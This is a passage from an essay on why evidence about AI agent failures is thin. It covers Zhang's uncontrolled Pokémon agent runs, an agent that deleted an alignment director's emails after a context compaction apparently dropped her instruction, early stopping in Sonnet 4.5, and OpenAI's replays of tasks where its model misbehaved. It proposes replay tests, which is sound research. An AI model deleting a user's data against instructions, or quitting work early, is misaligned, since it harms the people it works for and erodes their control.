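None of these field records has a proper comparison group. Zhang's second Pokémon run took half as long as his first, but the model version, the prompt and the harness had all changed. He had also intervened in the first run, for example telling the agent to speak to a character twice to get a key. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from telling the agent to play as a newcomer. Zhang asks readers not to treat the project as a benchmark.

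The publicly known cases are also unrepresentative. An agent that deletes an alignment director's email makes the news, but agents that keep following instructions after a compaction go unreported, so that one incident can't provide a failure rate. Many failures also go unreported because nobody notices them. If the library agent lost the interface rule and renamed a function that few programs use, months could pass before anyone complained, and by then the summary might be gone.

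The basic facts of even a well-known incident can be uncertain. TechBriefly says the agent deleted more than 200 emails, The Daily Star says it trashed and archived hundreds, and the AI Incident Database records only that it reportedly "attempted to delete" them.

The accounts of Sonnet 4.5 come from Cognition, which sells Devin, and Anthropic, which sells the model. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* promotes Cognition as a customer. Both companies admit faults in their own products, which makes the faults more believable, but their claims to have fixed them deserve more caution. For example, Anthropic's engineers wrote in one post that Opus 4.5 had "largely removed" the early stopping, and in another that it was "gone".

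Saved logs could supply some of the missing comparisons. To test its new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of past internal tasks in which its model had misbehaved. It warns that a replay can go differently by chance and that it couldn't reconstruct the environments perfectly. Someone with the full log of the inbox session could restart a copy of it many times from just after compaction, restoring Yue's instruction in half the runs. If deletions were just as common in both halves, the lost instruction would not be the explanation. In a second set of replays, they could remove any remaining order to be proactive from the agent's files.
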